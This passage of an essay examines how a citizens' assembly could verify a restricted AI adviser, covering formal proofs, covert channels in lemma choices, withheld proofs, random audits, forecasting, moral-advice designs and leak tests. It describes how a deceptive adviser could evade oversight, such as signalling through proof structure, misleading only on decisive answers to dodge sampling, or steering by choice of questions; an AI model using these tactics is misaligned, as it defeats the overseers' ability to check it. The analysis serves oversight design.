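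In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) connect these programs with the safety of oracles. They point out that checking a proof often takes much less computing than finding one. They put less trust in computer algebra systems, which simplify expressions and solve equations, because each is a large collection of methods that don't always fit together. For example, a system might cancel terms in (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 and report the solution x = 1, although the original fraction is 0/0 there and has no value. Sarma and Hay worry that a superintelligent system could exploit such faults. They suggest flagging every step of a proof that relies on computer algebra, and trusting the result less if the step comes early, since later steps can carry an error forward.

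After a checker accepts a proof, people still have to trust the checker, the computer and the axioms. They should also make sure the proof file adds no axioms and doesn't use Lean's "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap. Running several checkers reduces dependence on any one. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's claimed proof of a 47-year-old conjecture in computer science passed three independently written checkers.

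### The theorem proved and the question meant

A bigger risk is that the theorem doesn't answer the assembly's question. Suppose the project has a fund of $100 billion that pays out $3 billion at the end of each year, and members ask whether it can ever run out. The adviser proves that if the fund earns at least 3% every year, its balance never falls below $100 billion. The theorem is true, but the members were worried about bad years, which it excludes. If the fund loses 20% in its first year and earns exactly 3% in every later year, it can't make its full payment in year 51.

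Assumptions can also contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that the fund earns at least 3% every year and also that it loses money in at least one year, no future can satisfy both. Any conclusion then has a valid proof, including that the fund will triple. The assembly can guard against this by requiring one worked example, with a figure for every year, that satisfies all the assumptions.

So it matters who writes the formal statement. Klainerman (2026) warns in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* against treating "Lean-verified" as conclusive, because someone has to establish that the statement and its assumptions capture the intended claim. If the adviser writes the statement, it can choose a question whose answer suits its maker. The assembly could instead have two specialists, one chosen by each side, translate the question separately, and then ask for a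 checked proof that their versions are equivalent. If the versions aren't equivalent, the members have probably found an ambiguity in their question. Most members would still have to trust the specialists, since few could read either version.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all mathematics, but two people can still agree on what a one-page statement about a fund means.

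They also show that an explanation can be wrong even when the formal proof beside it is valid. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument was that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who saw the original argument next to the accepted proof might have thought that Lean had verified the argument.

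Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. For instance, one step in the written paper requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. An assembly should therefore treat an explanation as unverified even if it comes with a verified proof.

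### Passing on only "valid"

A valid proof can also contain unnecessary material. The adviser could add true but irrelevant lemmas (intermediate results), give them suggestive names or take an indirect route, and the checker would still accept the proof. By choosing whether to include each of 100 harmless lemmas, the adviser could convey 100 bits, five times as many as the assembly's 20 public yes-or-no answers.

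A strict design therefore hides the proof from readers and shows them only the human-written statement and the checker's confirmation that the proof is valid. If the checker reports at a set time, the adviser can send at most one bit per statement, because a valid proof has either arrived by then or it hasn't.

The adviser can't use this bit to assert something false, as it could with an ordinary "yes", but it can withhold a proof. An adviser that wants the project built might prove that the fund survives mild recessions, but send nothing when members ask for a proof that a severe one would empty it. Members couldn't tell whether the statement was false, too hard to prove or inconvenient for the adviser. They could ask an adviser from a different maker to prove the same statement, since it might have no reason to withhold the proof.

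The strict design also prevents members from learning why a theorem holds, which is often the most useful thing a proof teaches. If the question isn't urgent, a panel could read the proof after the vote, when any message in it could no longer affect the decision.

### 722 manuscripts

People rarely formalised proofs because it took so long, but AI has made it much faster. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

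On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

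The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure isn't an error rate, because outside mathematicians had barely begun to read the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total.

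Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. An assembly should likewise ask its adviser which statements it tried and failed to prove. A proof is equally valid whether the adviser attempted one statement or 4,000, but the failed attempts may show members where the case for the project is weak. The three withdrawals also suggest starting any checks with the results that others depend on.

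Experts find some of the manuscripts hard to follow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. If a specialist has to sort through the manuscripts to find what matters, members with no mathematical training could not do it without help.

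### Code: tests and proofs

Suppose the adviser writes a program that sets the project's annual payment at 1% of national income. The clerks can run it on data from the past 50 years and compare the results with their own calculations. Programmers call such checks unit tests, and passing them shows that the program works on those 50 inputs.

Programs usually have far too many possible inputs to test them all. If the program takes a year and an income, each stored as a 32-bit number, it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years. A program that paid 1% until 2070 and 1.5% afterwards would pass every test on past data. Testing random years over the coming century would soon reveal the change, but would almost certainly miss an error that occurred only for one income in one year.

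A formal proof that the program pays 1% for every possible input would rule out both faults. Sarma and Hay noted that these proofs are often harder to produce than the software itself, so industry mostly reserves them for hardware and critical systems. AI may now be making such proofs easier to produce.

Somebody still has to write the specification, which defines what the program must do. If it covers only the payment, a program that also sends the assembly's records to the adviser's maker could satisfy it. The clerks also have to trust the income figures and the software that turns the code into machine instructions. And a parameter that reflects a value judgment, such as a discount rate, can pass any test and any proof.

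### Forecasts and the outcome nobody sees

The assembly can check a forecast without a special program by waiting to see whether the event happens. It can then score the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which works as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If the adviser gives a pilot a 70% chance of success and the pilot fails, the forecast may still have been reasonable. If events that the adviser rates at 70% actually happen only 60% of the time, the assembly would need about 170 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level, which would take 17 years at ten forecasts a year.

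Even a long forecasting record is evidence only about the kinds of question it covers. An adviser that predicts next year's construction costs well may be poor at predicting what people will need in a century, and nobody voting now will live to check those predictions. It might also forecast honestly for years and then mislead the assembly once, when the stakes are highest.

The assembly wants to know what will happen if it funds the project and what will happen if it doesn't, but it can only score the forecast for the option it chooses. An adviser could push for approval by forecasting the project's results honestly but claiming that rejecting it would destroy 50,000 jobs. If members believe the claim and approve the project, nobody can score that forecast. If a policy can vary by region, the assembly could adopt it in ten of 20 regions, chosen at random, and score forecasts for both groups,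 but this isn't possible for a single national project.

### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school-level mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

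As training went on, people with little time to check became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training used only a model as the checker. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones. A method that can help people follow correct reasoning can therefore also make wrong reasoning harder to spot.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a related method to whole proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. Its verifier learned from proofs graded by human experts, and a further check tested whether the faults it reported were real. The system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. However, its verifier wasn't a weaker model, so the result is little evidence of whether a weak checker can keep up with a strong prover.

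Answers to research problems are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, ten problems set by experts to test whether AI could produce correct, checkable proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but another it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

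Both the 2024 and the 2025 methods relied on humans to supply correct answers or expert grades. There is no answer key for a question such as how much a future family's claim should count. A trainer could reward arguments that a weaker checker accepts, but couldn't tell whether the model was learning the helpful role or the sneaky one. The model's arguments might become very clear without becoming more likely to be right.

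### When members can check only 5%

Suppose the adviser sends 100 outputs and the clerks have time to check a random 5% of them. If one output is bad, they have a 5% chance of catching it. If 20 are bad, and each of the 20 independently has a 5% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the clerks always check exactly five of the 100, the 64% rises to 68%. In either case, they catch only one of the 20 on average. These figures assume that a check always reveals a bad output. If the clerks miss half the bad outputs they look at, the 5% falls to 2.5% and the 64% to about 40%.

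An adviser that misleads often therefore runs a real risk of being caught, but one that misleads only in the answer that decides the vote escapes a random check 95% of the time. As with citations, the clerks should check every answer that could change the decision. They should also check a random sample of the rest, drawn only after the adviser has submitted everything. If they find a bad answer, they should stop relying on the others until somebody has checked them, since correcting one mistake would leave the other 19 in place.

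Machine checking lets the clerks concentrate on the outputs that a program can't check. If 60 of the 100 outputs are formal proofs of statements that the assembly wrote, a program can check all 60. The clerks' five checks then cover 12.5% of the other 40.

### Which of the assembly's questions have a verifier?

| Question | What could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Do the project's costs add up to the stated total? | The clerks' own addition |
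| Does the payment program follow the agreed rule? | A proof checker, once someone has written the rule formally |
| Will the next pilot meet its targets? | The pilot's result, perhaps a year later |
| Is there a cheaper plan that would do the same job? | Engineers, if the adviser supplies a plan; usually nothing if it says no |
| Has everyone missed an important consideration? | Members' own judgement, if the adviser names one; nothing if it says no |
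| Will the project help people in a century? | The outcome, long after the vote |
| How much should a future family's claim count? | Nothing that both sides would accept |
| Should the assembly fund the project? | Nothing that both sides would accept |

If the assembly allows only answers that somebody can verify before it votes, the adviser can fully answer the first two questions, and the third if the vote can wait for the pilot. On the fourth, it can offer a cheaper plan if it finds one, but it usually can't prove that none exists. On the fifth, members can confirm that a consideration is new to them and check any facts behind it, but they have to decide for themselves how much it matters.

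## How much moral advice survives

Members can't check a verdict on how much a future family's claim should count, but moral advice includes much more than verdicts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argue in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that AI could reduce moral errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. An adviser can help with all three without telling anyone what to conclude.

Suppose members ask whether a life in 2126 should count as much as one today. A good adviser with no restrictions might contribute any of the following:

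- An empirical premise, such as the chance that humanity survives until 2126.
- A consequence of a principle. If a life loses 1% of its weight with each year of delay, one life today outweighs about 150 lives in 500 years.
- An inconsistency. A member may say that dates don't matter, yet prefer saving ten people now to saving fifteen in a century.
- A distinction. A future life might count for less because of its date, or only because nobody is sure that anyone will live it.
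- A counterexample. If we owe nothing to people who don't exist yet, it would be fine to bury a bomb with a 120-year timer.
- A neglected consideration, such as that the people of 2126 have no vote in the assembly.
- An argument. Distance in space doesn't reduce what a life counts for, and distance in time seems no different.
- A verdict, such as "yes, equally".

| Contribution | Yes or no | Facts | Calculations | Citations | Proofs |
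|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical premise | One per question | Yes | Forecasts | Yes | No |
| Consequence of a principle | Only to confirm a guess | No | If numerical | If published | Yes |
| Inconsistency | Only that one exists | No | If numerical | If published | Yes |
| Distinction | No | No | No | If published | Rarely |
| Counterexample | No | Real cases | If numerical | If published | To formal claims |
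| Neglected consideration | No | If factual | A missing parameter | If published | Rarely |
| Argument | No | No | No | If published | Valid steps, not premises |
| Verdict | Yes, without reasons | No | Hidden in the weights | Somebody else's | Only "if these premises, then this" |

Citations preserve the most moral advice, because philosophers have written about future people for decades, but an adviser limited to citations can't pass on anything new. Yes-or-no answers preserve the least, because they let the adviser give a verdict but not the argument or counterexample a member would need to judge it. If the designer fears that the adviser will decide the question for the assembly, "Should a life in 2126 count equally?" is the worst question to allow. "Does this principle imply that one life today outweighs 100 lives in 500 years?" is much safer, because members can work out the answer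 themselves.

### Conflicts among a member's own principles

Consistency checks survive restriction well. Suppose a member writes down four statements:

1. A life counts the same in any century.
2. If nothing else differs, the assembly should save more lives rather than fewer.
3. The assembly should fund a clinic that will save ten people this year, not a sea wall that will save fifteen in 2126.
4. Nothing else differs between the clinic and the wall.

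The adviser replies "1, 2, 3 and 4", meaning that these statements can't all be true, though any three of them can. She can confirm this herself in a minute, and she can resolve the conflict by rejecting any one of the four. She might give up the first, or realise that the fourth is false because she thinks an assembly owes more to the people who elected it. The adviser has found the conflict without saying which statement is wrong.

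The adviser can still steer her by choosing which conflicts to report. If her statements contain five conflicts and the adviser mentions only the two that weaken the case against the project, she will probably revise her views in the project's favour. The assembly should therefore require the adviser to report every minimal conflict, meaning every set of statements that can't all be true but would be consistent if she dropped any one of them. The adviser should list these conflicts in the order she wrote the statements.

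An assembly can also contradict itself when none of its members does. Suppose the 200 members vote on three statements.

| Members | Future lives count equally | If they do, we should fund the project | We should fund the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | Yes | No | No |
| 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (140) | Yes (130) | No (130) |

Each group's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An adviser can point it out, as could anyone who tallied the votes. Somebody then has to decide whether the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion should prevail. An adviser that recommended either procedure would be deciding whether the project goes ahead.

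### A theorem about future populations

Proofs can give members moral insights they would be unlikely to find alone. The best examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Population ethics matters to the assembly if the project would allow many people to be born who otherwise would not exist.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Most people find this hard to believe. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes many results in the field showing that rejecting it conflicts with principles that seem obviously right.

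Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a proof of one such result that takes only three steps. It uses three conditions:

- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher level of wellbeing is better.
- *Dominance Addition.* Making everyone better off and adding extra people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
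- *Inequality Aversion.* Take a small group at a high level of wellbeing and a group at a low level, and pick any level in between. If the low group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the level in between.

The proof also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if outcome A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

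Suppose a life at wellbeing 100 is excellent and a life anywhere from 1 to 3 is barely worth living. The starting population is 40 million people at 100.

| Population | How it compares with the row above |
|---|---|
| 40 million people at 100 | |
| 40 million at 101, plus a huge number of extra people at 1 | At least as good, by Dominance Addition |
| All of them at 2 | At least as good, by Inequality Aversion, if there are enough extra people |
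| All of them at 3 | Better, by Egalitarian Dominance |

The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the 40 million excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of extra people is large enough. If an outcome's value were its total wellbeing, 3.96 billion extra people would be enough, because the total is 8 billion both before and after the levelling.

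A member who follows the table knows that she can't accept all three conditions, keep transitivity and reject the Repugnant Conclusion, but she can't learn from the proof which of these to change. Three members who accept the proof can still respond to it differently. One may accept the Repugnant Conclusion, while another decides that adding people with poor but worthwhile lives can make the world worse. A third might reject Inequality Aversion. Thomas notes that this condition's failure would be unsurprising if some differences in wellbeing were categorically more important than others, so that no number of small gains could make up for losing something excellent.

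Because some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, Arrhenius looked for a theorem that would trouble them too. His 2011 result keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four conditions:

- Giving one person a slightly better life is no better than raising some sufficiently large number of people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones.
- A slight loss to one well-off person can be outweighed by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
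- There is some number of lives full of suffering such that adding them is no better than adding any number of people with lives worth living.
- Whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

Arrhenius argues that no ranking of populations can meet all five conditions. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could establish only a slightly weaker result, in which the existing population may depend on how many terrible lives there are and how terrible they are. Thomas thinks the corrected conclusion is not much less repugnant. But versions of the theorem appeared in 2009 and 2011, and Thomas's note is dated April 2016. An assembly given the published proof before then could have relied on a leading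 specialist's faulty argument. An assembly should ask for a version of the proof that a proof checker has accepted.

Parent and Benzmüller (2023) show in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* that this is feasible. They encoded a version of Parfit's paradox in Isabelle, a proof system similar to Lean, and used it to test ways of avoiding the contradiction. Some philosophers have proposed giving up transitivity altogether. Parent and Benzmüller found that it is enough to weaken transitivity to a requirement that only rules out cycles in which each outcome is better than the next. Another weakening, which allows for differences too small to notice, doesn't avoid the contradiction. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the Repugnant Conclusion more or less persuasive.

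Members can also reject a condition that specialists consider obvious. Knutsson points out that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making some happy people happier can counterbalance someone else's suffering. He thinks a satisfactory theory should reject such trades, so he doesn't think those theorems threaten views like his. The short proof above involves no suffering, but anyone can question its conditions in the same way.

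The names of the conditions can influence members. Arrhenius calls two of his "Non-Elitism" and "Weak Non-Sadism", and few politicians would want to vote against either. The name "Repugnant Conclusion" also contains a judgment. The clerks should label the conditions A, B and C. They should also choose which theorem members see first, since an adviser biased towards building the project could pick one whose conflict is easiest to resolve by favouring larger future populations.

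Before anyone spends a week on this, the assembly should find out whether the disagreement affects its decision. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that all the rival theories would recommend the same policy, given the facts about climate change. If all the members' views favour the project, or none do, they can vote without settling the paradox.

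### A distinction that nobody asked for

Suppose 90 members say that a life in 2126 should count for less. Some mean that the date itself matters. Others doubt the project will reach those people, expect them to be richer, or think an assembly has special duties to its own citizens. Only the first group rejects another member's view that lives count equally in every century. Those who doubt the project will reach people in 2126 disagree with her about a forecast, which better evidence could settle.

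An open-ended adviser could explain this distinction in two sentences, and the explanation might resolve more of the dispute than any theorem. A restricted adviser can't explain it unless somebody has published it and citations are allowed. Members could get it from the adviser with yes-or-no questions, but only if they had already thought of it. The separate parameters in a discounting calculation would help members notice that growth and time are different reasons to discount, but the calculation leaves out duties to fellow citizens.

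An adviser that may answer only what members ask also can't raise considerations they have neglected. Members would have to find these themselves or get them from other people. A philosopher who spent an afternoon with the assembly could probably supply the most familiar ones.

### Accepting a verdict on trust

A member who finds all this too much work could ask the adviser for a verdict and accept it. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because somebody else asserts it, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems stranger than believing a chemist about a chemical.

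In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills allows that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but argues that it doesn't normally pass on moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a similar case. Hills thinks people should aim for understanding, partly because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

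On this view, a member who approves the project because the adviser said "approve" is missing something even if the adviser is right. She can't explain her vote to a constituent whose clinic lost its funding. If next year's project would help people in 200 years instead of 100, she has to ask again. Hills doesn't object to hearing advice and then thinking through the reasons for it, but a bare verdict comes without reasons.

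Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). She points out that people ask each other for moral advice all the time, and that doing so is often responsible, for instance when someone suspects that self-interest is distorting her judgement. An assembly member whose region would get the construction jobs is in this position. People in 2126 will also care more about whether the assembly was right than whether it understood why.

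This is a good reply if the adviser is more reliable, but that is hard to establish. People can check a chemist's claims against experiments, but McGrath has argued in later work that they have no such independent check on supposed moral experts. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* discusses getting around this problem by finding the AI method that does best on questions with verifiable answers, then using it on philosophical questions without them. Success on the verifiable questions would be some evidence of reliability, but it wouldn't expose a fault that affects only ethics, such as a tendency to say what philosophers like to hear.

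Deference also harms a group more than it harms one person. Suppose the adviser is right about moral questions 90% of the time and each member is right 60% of the time. Any one member does better by deferring. But if all 200 members judged independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time, whereas if they all defer, the assembly is right only 90% of the time. Real members share an upbringing, newspapers and party leaders, so their errors overlap and the 99% is far too high. Even so, the defence of deference is more convincing for a few members with reason to doubt themselves than for all 200.

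It is also unclear whether people who follow moral advice have judged the adviser to be reliable. Krügel and colleagues report that participants in the footbridge experiment who followed ChatGPT's bare recommendation rated its moral authority at an average of only 2.29 out of 6. Some of them would have reached the same judgement without advice, but the others followed a source that they rated poorly and that had given opposite advice when researchers reworded the question.

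### An adviser that applies the member's own principles

Some designs are meant to keep more moral advice than a restriction to facts and proofs would allow, without letting the adviser impose its own values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that would take its values from the user, gather the relevant facts, and recommend the option that best fits the user's principles. Each recommendation would mean "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Users who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases and let the software work them out, or choose a ready-made version, such as one prepared by Catholic experts. A panel of moral experts would also add filters to stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal.

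Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this design respects autonomy and makes people more consistent. They give the example of someone who cares about animal welfare but lacks the time to find out which eggs to buy. The design suits such cases because the principle is clear and only the facts are missing.

The assembly's question is harder because members' principles are vague, and the adviser has to make them precise. Suppose a member says she would rather save ten people today than eleven in 2126, but would rather save 100 people in 2126 than ten today. Her answers fit any weight for a future life between 10% and 91% of a present one. If a programme would save 20 people in 2126 but take money from clinics that would have saved ten today, the adviser could recommend either option and still follow her principles faithfully. If it gives future lives a weight of 90%, the 20 count as 18 and it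 recommends the programme. With a weight of 23%, they count as 4.6 and it recommends the clinics.

The assembly can close most of this gap by allowing a recommendation only when it holds for every weight consistent with her answers. Otherwise, the adviser must report that her principles don't settle the matter and ask another question. Here, it would help to ask whether she would save 10 people today or 20 in 2126.

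A restricted adviser would also have to drop other parts of Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal. They want the software to suggest other moral values, use personal stories to encourage empathy, and eventually act as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". Those features might make it a better adviser, but they would remove the restriction. The experts' filters could also get around the restriction. A filter against advising theft is harmless enough, but the same panel could add one against "ignoring future generations", and every member's adviser would then lean towards the project, whatever principles the member had entered.

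### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this kind of adviser leaves people too passive. Users don't need to understand how their values lead to the recommendation, so their own moral reasoning may not improve. They may also be less inclined to question their values once a reliable machine has based advice on them.

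Their alternative is an assistant modelled on Socrates. The user proposes an answer first and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant asks whether her factual claims are true, whether her terms are clear and whether her conclusions follow. It tells her what the main ethical theories imply and points out when she departs from common opinion. It can also warn her that hunger or lack of sleep may be affecting her judgement. Lara's later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), again argues that such technology should strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves instead of directly influencing what they do.

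This design would recover most of what a yes-or-no adviser loses. The assistant could ask the 90 members why a life in 2126 counts for less, and each would have to say whether her reason was the date, the uncertainty or something else.

But questions can steer people as well as statements can. Neither "Would you tell a girl born in 2126 that her pain matters less because of her birthday?" nor "Would you let a child go hungry today for someone who may never exist?" contains a false claim. The question-asking chatbot that shifted the Hong Kong volunteers' moral ratings was close to a Socratic assistant with a hidden goal.

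An assistant can also choose whom to correct. If it mentions tiredness only to members who are leaning against the project, its warnings may all be true and still reduce the number of votes against the project.

Some of the steering comes from the designers. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to challenge anyone who justifies one decision by its effect on everybody's happiness and another by respect for persons regardless of happiness. It would ask for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. But many philosophers think there are several basic moral principles and no higher one. An assistant meant to have no ethical theory of its own would repeatedly press a member who holds that view to abandon it.

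The assembly could reduce these leaks by having supporters and opponents write a common list of questions in advance, which everyone would answer in full, in an order drawn by lot. The assistant could then no longer choose each question in response to the last answer, which is its most useful ability. A compromise is to let it choose from the list and publish its choices afterwards, so that the clerks can see whether opponents of the project got harder questions.

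### Pointing to arguments that humans wrote

The adviser could also recommend something to read. When a member asks whether a life in 2126 should count as much as a life today, it might return a page by Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible. Or it might return the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that equal weighting could demand enormous sacrifices from people alive today, and that morality doesn't require such sacrifices.

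Arguments of this kind have an important advantage over ones the adviser writes, because nobody wrote them to influence this assembly and critics have had years to find their faults. They also bring back distinctions and counterexamples, which facts and calculations can't supply.

The adviser still chooses the text. Picking one passage from a library of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one separately for each of the 200 members takes about 2,000 bits. An adviser that knew its readers could send the religious members a passage by a theologian and the accountants one by an economist, with both passages arguing for the same side. It could also choose where to end a quotation. Many philosophers state an opponent's view at its strongest before they attack it, and the adviser could leave out the attack.

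The assembly should therefore give everyone the same passages, in full sections, and pair each one with a reply chosen by the other side. This would remove the tailoring, but the library would still be biased. Older philosophy includes few authors from poor countries, and the adviser can't point to the best argument about the project if nobody has written it down.

### What happened when humans tried it

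Genetic counsellors have worked under a similar restriction for decades. They explain, for example, how likely a couple's child is to inherit a disorder and which tests are available. Their traditional rule, non-directiveness, is to give information, help clients work out what they value and support whatever they decide, without recommending a decision. The profession adopted it partly to distance itself from eugenics, in which experts had told people whether they should have children.

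Genetic counsellors find the rule of non-directiveness hard to follow. In *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling* (1997), Michie, Bron and colleagues analysed transcripts of 131 consultations and counted an average of about six pieces of advice and six evaluative remarks in each. The sessions were not rated as uniformly non-directive by the counsellors, the clients or the researchers. The counsellors were trained, believed in the rule and had no product to sell. An assembly shouldn't assume that an AI adviser follows such a rule just because its developer wrote it into the instructions.

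Clients ask for advice anyway, often with the question "What would you do?" Some want relief from a painful choice, and Krügel and colleagues give the same explanation for why people follow a chatbot's moral advice. Others reasonably think that someone who has seen hundreds of families make the same decision has learned something from it. A counsellor who declines to answer may seem evasive, and some clients will take the refusal as disapproval.

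The comparison with the assembly is imperfect in two ways. A couple's decision mostly affects their own family, so respect for their autonomy is a strong reason not to direct them. Autonomy is a weaker reason for withholding advice from the assembly's members, because their decision affects people in 2126 who have no say. But a counsellor who lets an opinion slip influences one couple, while an adviser with a slight bias could push all 200 members the same way.

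### Moral mistakes that last longer

The most serious objection to restriction is that it may preserve moral errors. Lara and Deckers raise a related worry about machines that make people's moral decisions for them. They argue that moral progress would stop if a machine enforced the values of its time, and give nineteenth-century views about slavery and the role of women as examples. A restricted adviser does not enforce values, but it might do little to correct them. A restricted adviser to a slave-owning parliament could have correctly calculated the profits of the slave trade and confirmed that the members' principles were consistent, but an open-ended adviser might have told them that they were doing something terrible.

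Defenders of the restriction can reply that humans came up with the arguments against slavery without AI. The restriction applies only to the adviser, so philosophers, campaigners and the members can still argue about anything, though they will take longer to find such arguments than a very capable AI system would.

How much the restriction delays a moral insight depends on the kind of insight. Fifteen years passed between Parfit's 1984 discussion of the Repugnant Conclusion and the first of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems. A restricted adviser that may send proofs could shorten such a wait as much as an open-ended one could, provided that somebody asks it the right question. It helps people much less to notice that a question exists. Humans may take decades to notice one, or never notice it, and the delay harms the people they wrong in the meantime.

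The reply is therefore stronger when a decision can wait or members can reverse it. If the assembly wrongly rejects the project, it can vote again in a few years, and the main loss is a delay in the benefits, unless the opportunity has gone. If it wrongly approves the project, it can stop paying, though it won't recover what it has spent. An assembly that had to make a permanent choice this month would have a much better reason to want every argument now, but it would also have more to lose if the adviser misled it.

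The assembly could also take a slower route and let the adviser send its own arguments to a small panel of philosophers with opposing views, who would have a year to examine them. The philosophers could pass on only the arguments they can restate in their own words and defend in public, each with the best reply they can find. The adviser might win over the panel, and the panel might reject a good argument because it is unfamiliar. But a year is a small part of the century before the project's benefits arrive, and the other 200 people would hear the argument from someone they can question.

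## Testing a restricted adviser for leaks

A leak is influence that gets through a permitted output despite a restriction meant to stop it. Every kind of permitted output can leak, but how much it leaks depends on the adviser, so the designer has to measure it. The procedure here combines parts of existing experiments, but none of those experiments ran all of it.

### Two advisers with opposite goals

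The developer builds two versions of the adviser, secretly instructing one to get the project approved and the other to get it rejected. Both must obey the same restriction. The evaluator randomly assigns each participant to one version, lets them consult it, and asks them to rate their support for the project from 0 to 100. If the restriction works perfectly, the two groups' averages will differ only by chance. A larger gap indicates how much the secret instructions still influenced participants despite the restriction.

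The two opposed versions of the adviser work from the same facts, so the gap in support between them comes from their goals. Comparing one adviser with no adviser would not isolate this effect, because honest information also changes people's minds. If the facts favour the project, an honest adviser might raise support by ten points.

A full test needs three more groups. One has no adviser, and the other two consult open-ended versions of the adviser with the same pair of opposite goals. Comparing the gap between these two groups with the gap between the restricted groups shows how much influence the restriction removes. If even the open-ended advisers produce no gap, their instructions have probably failed, and a small gap between the restricted groups is little evidence that the restriction works.

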